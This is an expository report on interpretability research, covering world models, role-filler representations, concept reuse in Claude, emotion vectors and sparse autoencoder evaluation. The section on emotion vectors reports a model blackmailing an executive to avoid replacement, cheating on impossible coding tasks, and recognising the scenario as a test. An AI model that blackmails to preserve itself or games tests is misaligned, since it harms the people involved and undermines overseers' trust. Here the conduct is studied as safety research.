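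Some of these results depend on the details of the test. The Othello scores come from only 210 openings, all made of the same ten moves in different orders. Changing the order can change which discs are captured, and therefore the board, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising rearranged moves. But the test leaves out the middle and end of the game. Random labels also put a square-by-square representation at a disadvantage. Two boards that differ by one disc have similar representations, so a model will tend to give them the same label. That could explain a low score for telling boards apart, but not why a model gives the same board different labels.

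Models with better scores were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as working out which player has more discs. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a simpler test, in which a frog jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". The model gets only the calls and has to keep track of where the frog is. Models did well with two or three pads but worse as the number grew.

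This result and the edits to Othello-GPT can both be right. The edits show what the trained model uses to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues' test shows what a model learns when further training changes its weights. A model might learn a new task without using a board representation it already has.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not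 include distance.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the model probably couldn't have learned the masses from positions. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of similarly heavy bodies, whose masses can be inferred from their orbits, and that model didn't recover Newton's law either.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to the training set-up. It reports that transformers can learn a Newtonian model if nearby positions have similar encodings, the encodings are stable, and they see only a short stretch of the past. With a long stretch, they learn a model more like Kepler's, which describes the shape of the whole orbit. This makes sense because a transformer that can see most of an ellipse can continue it without calculating forces. Kepler's model is also a structured representation of the solar system, but it leaves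 out the forces, which Vafa and colleagues tested for.

### Who chases whom

A board has 64 fixed squares, so a network can give each one its own directions. Sentences are harder to represent, because almost any noun can be the subject or the object, and simply adding the word vectors loses the order. If the vector for "dogs" is (1, 2) and the vector for "cats" is (3, 1), the nouns add up to (4, 3) in both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs".

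McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test the solution that Zhang and McCoy also propose, which is to multiply each word by its role before adding. In their terms, the word is a filler. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and multiply every entry of the filler by every entry of its role:

| | "dogs chase cats" | "cats chase dogs" |
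|---|---|---|
| Subject | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Object | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums are now different, and a later layer can recover the words. Averaging the first two entries and then the last two gives (1, 2), which is "dogs", the subject of the first sentence.

In general, the proposed activation is

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

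where each f is a filler, each r is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication in the table. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure need not be visible in the individual numbers.

To test the equation, McCoy and colleagues fitted its vectors to a network's activations, then replaced the activations with the equation's output and checked whether the network still answered correctly. Their most detailed test used GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's freely downloadable language model, on six tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, short computer programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. At every layer, they replaced the activations for all the parts of the input that varied. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

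They also edited the structure. For example, they subtracted "polite" as a modifier of the object from the activations for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and added it as a modifier of the subject. The edit succeeded if the model then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Changing roles worked much less well when they edited only the activations at the word they were moving, so the model seems to spread information about structure over several words.

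A model could also avoid the problem with plain addition by having a separate vector for every combination, such as "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the equation, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on those. If the model used separate vectors, the equation would have no way to predict the missing combinations. For almost all of the networks, the equation did much better than placing the missing items at random, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

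Zhang and McCoy report that the equation explains over 90% of the variation in the activations of models built to summarise sentences as vectors, but for three language models they report only that it explains over 60%. The unexplained variation might be noise or information irrelevant to these tests. The researchers also chose the roles themselves and mostly used sentences from fixed templates. A good fit doesn't show that the network uses every role in the equation or that it performs the multiplication.

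Replacing an activation with the equation's output can even make the sentence easier to reconstruct. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real activations and 96% from the equation's versions. They conclude that the model has this structure but implements it imperfectly. That's plausible, but the equation starts from the correct words and roles, so it may also restore details the model had lost.

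### Same output, different insides

Networks that produce the same output may differ in how well organised they are inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" and "entangled" representations. In a fractured representation, the network splits information about one thing into disconnected pieces. In an entangled one, things that should be independent interfere with each other.

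Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so researchers can display any neuron's activity across the picture as an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the usual way to reproduce the finished pictures. The evolved networks were much tidier inside. In one that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth, whereas changes to the conventionally trained version tended to distort the picture.

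These networks are tiny, and each draws only one picture. The evolved ones also developed very differently, because people kept choosing pictures that had promising variations. The comparison may therefore not hold for large language models, and Kumar and colleagues present the wider claim as a hypothesis. The circles for modular addition show that ordinary training can produce tidy structure, at least on a simple task and with a penalty on large weights.

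The same addition network also shows that a model's internal structure can change with little change in its performance. The network first memorised its training examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, its loss barely changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones, but removing the five circles did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs. The network was moving from memorised answers to using the circles.

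Interventions can reveal such differences. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data and still respond differently when someone changes part of them. For example, if a model stored a second, disconnected copy of an Othello disc, flipping the first copy might leave it predicting a mixture of moves from two different boards. But a mixed result wouldn't prove that the board representation was fractured. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer could flip it back because it also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves, so they had to repeat the edit at each later layer.

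## Reusable concepts: one internal pattern serving many tasks and decisions

Othello-GPT only predicts moves, so it uses its internal board for nothing else. A general-purpose language model chooses verbs, answers questions, translates and plans, so researchers can check whether it uses the same internal pattern for all of these tasks. Such reuse is part of what makes a representation a concept under the working definition, and philosophers and psychologists apply a similar criterion to people.

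### What a concept has to do

If you can think that John is happy and that Harry is tall, you can also think that Harry is happy. The philosopher Gareth Evans called this the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who has a concept can combine it with any of their other concepts, apart from combinations that make no sense, such as a happy number. Combining concepts also reduces how many are needed. With 50 US states and 10 things to ask about each, 60 concepts are enough to form 500 questions.

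Concepts also support inference. Someone who doesn't see that a bachelor must be unmarried hasn't grasped what a bachelor is. Concepts apply to new cases too, so a child who has met only spaniels and terriers can recognise a greyhound as a dog and expect it to bark. Psychologists often test concepts by asking people to sort unfamiliar examples or guess properties they can't see.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models can have several kinds of understanding, some more demanding than others. In *conceptual understanding*, a model uses one internal pattern to connect the different appearances of a thing. For example, a latent for eyes responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the text-message face ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes. In *state-of-the-world understanding*, the model connects such patterns into facts. Its weights might detect the "Golden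 Gate Bridge" direction and add an "in San Francisco" direction. In *principled understanding*, a compact rule replaces memorised facts, as when a small network learned to add by going around a circle.

Beckmann and Queloz think that all of these exist in language models alongside much cruder shortcuts, and that a model may use several mechanisms at once for the same task. Conceptual understanding, as they define it, requires less than a concept in the sense used here, because a pattern could unify every mention of a bridge, in words and pictures, and still affect only one kind of answer.

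A sceptic can explain many of the patterns without assuming that the model understands anything. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated several well-known probing studies using static word vectors in place of a model's activations. A word's static vector records which other words tend to appear near it, and is the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name, and a linear probe on the result explained 50–59% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with 88–91% for probes on the language model Llama-2. Places further east tended to have names whose vectors were closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", so a probe can estimate longitude from vocabulary.

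Llama-2 did better mostly because it put places in the right country. Within a country, the correlation between its predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. Barenholtz concludes that decoding can't establish that language models have a map of the world, not that they lack one. Changing a model's activations could provide better evidence, because the static vectors can't explain the effects of those changes.

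### A grid of tasks

One way to test for a concept is to find a pattern in one task, change the same pattern in other tasks, and record the effects in a grid. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has a concept of plural. They give it three tasks: picking a verb ("The dog near the gate [is/are]"), picking a pronoun ("it" or "they"), and answering a question about a short story ("Did one animal bark, or several?"). For each task, they subtract the average activation for singular examples from the average for plural ones to get a direction. They then take new singular examples from every task and raise the strength along each direction to its usual value for plurals. Each cell shows how often the answer changed to the one that would be right for a plural.

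| Direction found in | Changed in verb task | Changed in pronoun task | Changed in question task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb task | 94% | 3% | 1% |
| Pronoun task | 85% | 90% | 78% |
| Question task | 80% | 83% | 88% |

Random directions of the same size change at most 2% of answers in any task.

The direction from the verb task has the highest score in the grid, but its average effect on the other two tasks is (3 + 1)/2 = 2%, about what a random direction achieves. It looks like an instruction to write a plural verb, though researchers who tested it only on verbs would probably name it "plural". The direction from the pronoun task averages (85 + 78)/2 = 81.5% on the other two tasks, which is 91% of its effect on its own task, as we'd expect from a concept. A local direction like the one from the verb task is realistic, since Lasri and colleagues found that BERT stores number for verbs separately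 from number for nouns.

The pronoun and question directions might be the same pattern, found twice. If their dot product is close to 1, they probably are. If it is close to 0, the model may have two separate patterns that both affect all three tasks.

A row of high numbers can still be misleading, because the direction might only make plural-sounding words such as "are", "they" and "several" more likely. A question like "Was the animal alone?" would help to rule this out, since the answer for a plural is "no". The researchers should also choose the intervention strength once, in the source task, and use it in every task, because a strong enough intervention can change almost any answer. They should then make a second grid, removing the direction from plural examples to see whether the model relies on it.

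A low score is also ambiguous, because the model might read grammatical number from a different word or an earlier layer when it does the question task. In that case, the researchers made the right change but at the wrong word or layer.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach "Austin" in two steps (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

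The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a second network, called a replacement model, to imitate the parts of Claude that process each word separately. It has 30 million latents, most of them inactive on any given prompt. The researchers then draw a graph of how latents raise or lower each other's activity on the way to the answer, cut the weak links, and group latents that seem to have related meanings. "Texas" is therefore a name for a group of latents. One of them responds to Texas law and government, which has little to do with Dallas but could matter in another prompt.

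The graph showed both the two-step route and a shortcut. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the latents' activity in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected a group that prepares the model to name a capital. Claude then answered with other states' capitals. Suppressing the group that prepares a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

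They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a "California" group in the position where "Texas" had been. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", Claude answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model combines a state with a request for its capital, as the generality constraint requires. Other swaps worked too, but places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, so the recombination isn't equally easy for everything that has a capital. All of these swaps stay within one task. To test another, one could swap Texas for California in "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is" and see whether "Houston" becomes "Los Angeles".

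### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They describe the computation as having three parts: an operation (find the opposite), a word to apply it to ("small"), and a language for the answer. They replaced each part separately.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers replaced the "opposite" latents with latents that were active when Claude was asked in English for a synonym of "small". Claude then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the latents for small size with latents for heat, again from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Changing the latents that track the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

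Two operations, two words and three languages make 12 combinations. The original prompts cover three, and changing either the operation or the word in each language covers six more. The remaining three, a synonym of "hot" in each language, would require changing both at once, which would be a stricter test of whether the parts recombine freely.

Of the 27 latents in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after the weak links were cut. Counting active latents therefore overstates how much of the computation is shared. The shared parts also aren't neutral between languages, since the latents for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations. The synonym swap only started working at about four times the latents' natural strength.

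### One latent for sums and citations

The closest example to a cross-task result comes from arithmetic. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one latent responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and contributes to an answer ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same latent active in a list of academic references, just before Claude predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, though the text contains no explicit addition problem. When they replaced the latent with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if Claude was using the latent to add. The latent was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

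The researchers found a pattern in sums and changed it in citations. They did a similar test with a latent that responds to the word "green" in many contexts and can also act as a plan for a rhyme. In 25 short poems, they forced either this latent or one for "rabbit" to be active at the line break, before Claude began the next line. The line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases, and Claude often rearranged the rest of the line to reach it.

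The researchers say their method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes, though even these leave out most of what the model does. In poems, they found latents for planned words only about half the time. These experiments show that Claude has some reusable patterns, but not what share of its patterns are reusable. Failing to find a shared latent is weak evidence that the model lacks a shared pattern, partly because the replacement model may have split a single concept among several latents.

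### Desperation, calm and blackmail

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used stories to find activation patterns for emotions, then tested those patterns on decisions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. To get a vector for "desperate", they averaged the model's activations over the desperate stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed directions along which activations varied a lot in neutral text.

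The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, activated the "terrified" vector more strongly in the later layers. In passages about two people with different emotions, when the text referred back to one of them, the later layers activated the vector for that person's emotion more strongly. The model can therefore combine an emotion with a particular person, much as it combines a state with a capital.

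The researchers next asked the model to choose between two activities at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points, which would reduce 50% to about 15%.

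They also tested whether steering with the vectors affected misconduct. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. In another test, the model had to write programs for seven tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet, and the researchers counted how often it cheated.

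| Vector and behaviour | Vector subtracted | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate", blackmail | 0% | 72% |
| "Calm", blackmail | 66% | 0% |
| "Desperate", cheating on code | about 5% | about 70% |
| "Calm", cheating on code | about 65% | about 10% |

The added vectors were 5% as long as a typical activation in the blackmail scenario and 10% as long in the coding tasks. (A push can be small compared with the whole activation and still be large compared with the vector's usual strength.)

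These results fill one row of a grid of source and target tasks, with vectors taken from stories and tested on choices, blackmail and coding. The effects also fit the vectors' names fairly well. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so a vector for an unpleasant emotion doesn't always make the model behave worse. Adding a large amount of "angry" led the model to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. In the coding tasks, adding "desperate" increased cheating without any obvious sign of emotion in the model's writing.

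However, the blackmail results come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished version identified the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that emotion vectors are only one of many causes of these behaviours.

Barenholtz's objection applies to the first part of the study. Barenholtz used stories that a different model wrote under the same ban on naming the emotion, and found that averaged word vectors picked the right emotion out of 12 in 41–51% of cases, compared with about 8% for guessing. A story about desperation contains words like "arrest" and "eviction" even if it never says "desperate", so recognising emotions in new stories isn't good evidence of a concept. The Tylenol prompt is better evidence because almost all the words stay the same, and the steering results are better still.

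Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", and say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. They found no sign of a lasting emotional state belonging to Claude. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same ones are active for Claude, the user and fictional characters. A probe trained to detect a speaker's underlying emotion did well on the researchers' dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts the study as evidence of "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

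### Whose concept is it?

The researchers chose the word "desperate", and Claude used it to write the examples. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that finding concepts this way leaves their meaning open, because a set of examples can fit more than one concept.

One of Räz's cases is a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. Other researchers compared the image regions that most strongly activated each neuron with regions that a separate program had labelled, and matched one neuron to the label "airplane". But the program could only choose from a fixed list of labels. The best explanation on a list can still be wrong if the right one isn't on it, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the problem of a "bad lot". People could look at the image regions themselves, but Räz points out that the network may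 be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, everything it applies to, from its meaning. "Texas" and "the state whose capital is Austin" refer to the same place, so a swap that changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is compatible with the pattern meaning either one. Researchers could test which it means with a story in which Texas has moved its capital to Houston. If the pattern means "Texas", it should still be active when the story mentions the state, and the model should be able to use it to answer "Houston".

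The label "desperate" also has an alternative, "urgent", because the vector makes both words more likely. If the vector means "urgent" rather than "desperate", it should respond to a cheerful contestant with ten seconds left to win a quiz.

Räz's objection is strongest against names based only on examples. The increase in blackmail from 22% to 72% doesn't depend on what anyone calls the vector, and a name gains some support if it correctly predicts effects in tasks the researchers hadn't tried. But people still choose the tasks and decide what counts as the expected effect, so a grid can only help them choose between names that someone has thought to test. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial images designed to distinguish between the candidates, but still thinks there is evidence that networks learn real relations between concepts.

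### Concepts without a word

English has no word for a pair of numbers that end in 6 and 9, but Claude has a latent for it and uses it in both sums and citations. Sofroniew and colleagues found a pattern they called "deflected emotion" for situations in which someone hides an emotion, for example by staying outwardly calm when you'd expect them to be angry. People needed a phrase to describe each of these patterns, but could do so easily.

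Other patterns may be much harder to describe. Räz allows that people may be unable to understand some of what a network represents. Beckmann and Queloz expect that some features won't match any human concept, because training only rewards a model for drawing distinctions that improve its predictions.

Human languages also differ in the distinctions they draw. Some have only a few colour words and others have many. Räz discusses a study by Zaslavsky and colleagues of how speakers of different languages name the same set of colour samples. The researchers could closely predict each language's categories by assuming that it balances accuracy against the number of categories. A network has a different task and different limits on what it can store, so its most useful categories needn't be ones that people have named.

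Researchers can study a reusable pattern before they have a name for it by copying its strength from one input to another, across many tasks, and recording in a grid which answers change. They could then describe the pattern using half of the tasks and check whether the description predicts the changes in the other half. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would also change answers in several tasks, but its effect on questions about cars would be hard to predict from its effect on questions about cats.

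## Sparse dictionaries and neurons as the units to be named

The neuron that responds to cats and cars comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in *Zoom In*. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons are hard to name, and researchers found so many of them that much of the field switched to naming the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But it isn't clear that those latents are the model's own parts. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread the evidence against neurons, including evidence Cammarata had helped collect.

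### Three properties in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the overlapping directions that let a network store more properties than it has neurons.

Even two neurons can hold three properties. Suppose a layer uses the directions

cat (0.6, 0.8), car (0.6, −0.8), dog (−1, 0)

A picture of a cat gives the activation (0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a car gives (0.6, −0.8). The first neuron is at 0.6 for both, so by itself it looks like a neuron for cats and cars. The next layer can still separate the two pictures. For the cat picture, the strength is 1 along the cat direction, 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 along the car direction and −0.6 along the dog direction. If the next layer replaces negative strengths with zero, only the cat strength remains.

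A picture with both a cat and a car gives (1.2, 0). The strengths are 0.72 for cat, 0.72 for car and −1.2 for dog, which is still right. But if the picture also has a dog, the activation is (0.2, 0), and the strengths become 0.12, 0.12 and −0.2. The dog's strength is negative even though a dog is present, and the other two are close to zero. Superposition therefore works only when properties are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to follow this process completely, and showed that storing extra sparse features produces polysemantic neurons.

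Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, though. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three, and the simplest is that a network's directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with its neurons. The layer at the start of this report that stored number and tense is an example. It had two neurons, enough for each property to have its own, but both neurons responded to both properties.

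### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts, and it learns without anyone labelling the activations. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to make a copy of the activation, x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc and W_dec are grids of weights, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The two b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the average of

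‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose an SAE has learned the cat, car and dog directions and receives the activation (1.3, 1.6), which is roughly a cat at strength 2. Its encoder measures the strength along each direction and subtracts 0.1:

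cat: 0.78 + 1.28 − 0.1 = 1.96

car: 0.78 − 1.28 − 0.1 = −0.6, which becomes 0

dog: −1.3 − 0.1 = −1.4, which becomes 0

The decoder returns 1.96 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.18, 1.57). The squared error is about 0.016. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.392, so the total loss is 0.41. The SAE could make a perfect copy with cat at 2.08 and car at 0.08, but the penalty alone would be 0.43. Training therefore favours the slightly inaccurate copy, which needs only one latent.

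Real SAEs are much bigger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-entry activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Many newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. One, called TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero.

The loss depends only on the activation and its copy, so a dictionary that gives short, accurate copies scores well whether or not the model's later layers use the same directions.

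### Splitting and absorption

The sparsest description of a model's activations isn't always the one the model uses. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. The model needs only six directions, but an SAE with spare capacity might learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that each coloured shape activates one latent instead of two.

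This happens because the penalty grows with the total strength of the latents. Suppose "red" and "circle" are at right angles, and a red circle has strength 1 along each. With separate latents, the strengths add up to 2. A single "red circle" latent that points halfway between the two directions gives an equally good copy with a strength of only √2 (about 1.41). Researchers would then find latents for "red circle" and "blue square" but none for "red". Each name would be accurate, but the list wouldn't show that the model represents colour and shape along separate directions.

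This is an example of *splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides a general latent into narrower ones. A "dog" latent might be replaced by latents for greyhounds, spaniels and terriers. Smith doubts that splitting has a natural stopping point, since it is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. At the limit, an SAE could learn a separate latent for every example in its training data and reconstruct those examples very accurately without explaining anything.

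In *absorption*, the SAE keeps a general latent, but the latent fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover. Suppose a model has one direction for dogs and another for whatever distinguishes greyhounds, and a greyhound has strength 1 along both. The SAE can again reduce the total activation from 2 to 1.41 by learning a "greyhound" latent that includes the dog direction. The "dog" latent then stays at zero for greyhounds. It still activates on spaniels and terriers, so every example that activates it is a dog and the name looks right, but anyone who used it to detect dogs would miss every greyhound.

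### A test with known answers

The obvious way to check an SAE is to replace the model's activation with the SAE's copy and see how well the model still works. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability didn't realise this, perhaps partly because most SAE papers reported the damage on a linear scale. There, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although it is much worse. SAEs have changed since 2024, and it is hard to convert a loss into computing power accurately. Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

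Nobody has a list of a real model's true directions, so a better reconstruction wouldn't settle whether an SAE's latents are right. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from directions they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each SAE both numbers in advance by setting it to have 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

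They compared each true direction with the closest latent using cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first version of the test, all 3,200 directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although their copies explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

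In the second version, some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in language models. The rarest appeared in about 3 activations per million and the most common in about 6 per hundred. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all of those were the most common ones, probably because a rare direction adds little to the average error.

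TopK succeeded in the first version, so an SAE can recover the directions from this kind of data. The others' failures show that an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well using the wrong directions. With 32 times as many directions as dimensions, many different combinations of latents give nearly the same sum. But Korznikov and colleagues chose their directions at random, and the arrangement of directions in a trained model may make them easier or harder to find.

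### Dictionaries that are partly random

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and the SAE learned only the thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely determined what each latent responded to. In the third, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

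If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found the model's own directions, the ordinary SAEs should have won easily.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance that the copy explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, as scored by another language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known properties, such as sentiment, with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
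| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The directions in the third kind of SAE are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a very different direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the SAE can tilt each random direction a long way towards something useful. Such latents would still be poor estimates of the model's directions, yet they matched ordinary latents on interpretability.

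It is also less surprising that random parts do well because Gemma's activations are already organised. A random direction will line up slightly with many of the properties Gemma encodes, and a high threshold can pick out the inputs where one of them is strong. With 73,728 latents, there are many chances for this to produce something a person can name.

None of this counts against a latent that has passed its own tests. The evidence about the Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, comes from descriptions in several languages, pictures and changes to Claude's answers, not from its dictionary's average score. But an SAE's high score alone doesn't show that the model uses a given latent.

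### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. Some of its many comparisons had succeeded by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, SAEs and even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

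For SAEs, the main evidence comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active.

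In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially among the larger ones. Heap and colleagues ran a control in which every word received a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the random networks kept some structure from the text. If "dog" always enters a network as the same vector, even random layers will turn it into a recognisable pattern of activations. An SAE can then learn a latent that is accurately named as the word "dog", even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

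The latents did differ in how many words they responded to. In random networks, each latent tended to respond to one word or a handful, whatever the layer. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as you would expect if they tracked something more abstract. A latent that responds to "greyhound", "barked" and "on a lead" is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds only to "dog", even if their descriptions are equally accurate.

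SAEs do better on some other tests. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from models with random weights. Researchers can also compare dictionaries of different sizes. If the same latent appeared in a dictionary of 512 latents and in one 256 times as large, it couldn't be a product of the chosen size. It would then be more likely to reflect real structure in the activations, though that structure could still come from the text and play no part in the model's decisions.

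The early layers of InceptionV1 contain neurons that detect curves at different angles, but nobody had found detectors for some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found additional curve detectors that fill some of these gaps. This is more convincing than finding a latent that merely looks interpretable, because the known neurons already gave reason to expect detectors at the missing angles.

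### The V in the cat and the car

Cammarata's essay revisits the same network. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron has a single content, and "cats and cars" was the wrong name for it. A plain V should then activate it even with no cat or car nearby.

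Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car detector in one layer seemed to spread its signal across a group of dog neurons in the next. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues thought this stored the car so that later neurons could recover it from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the right kind.

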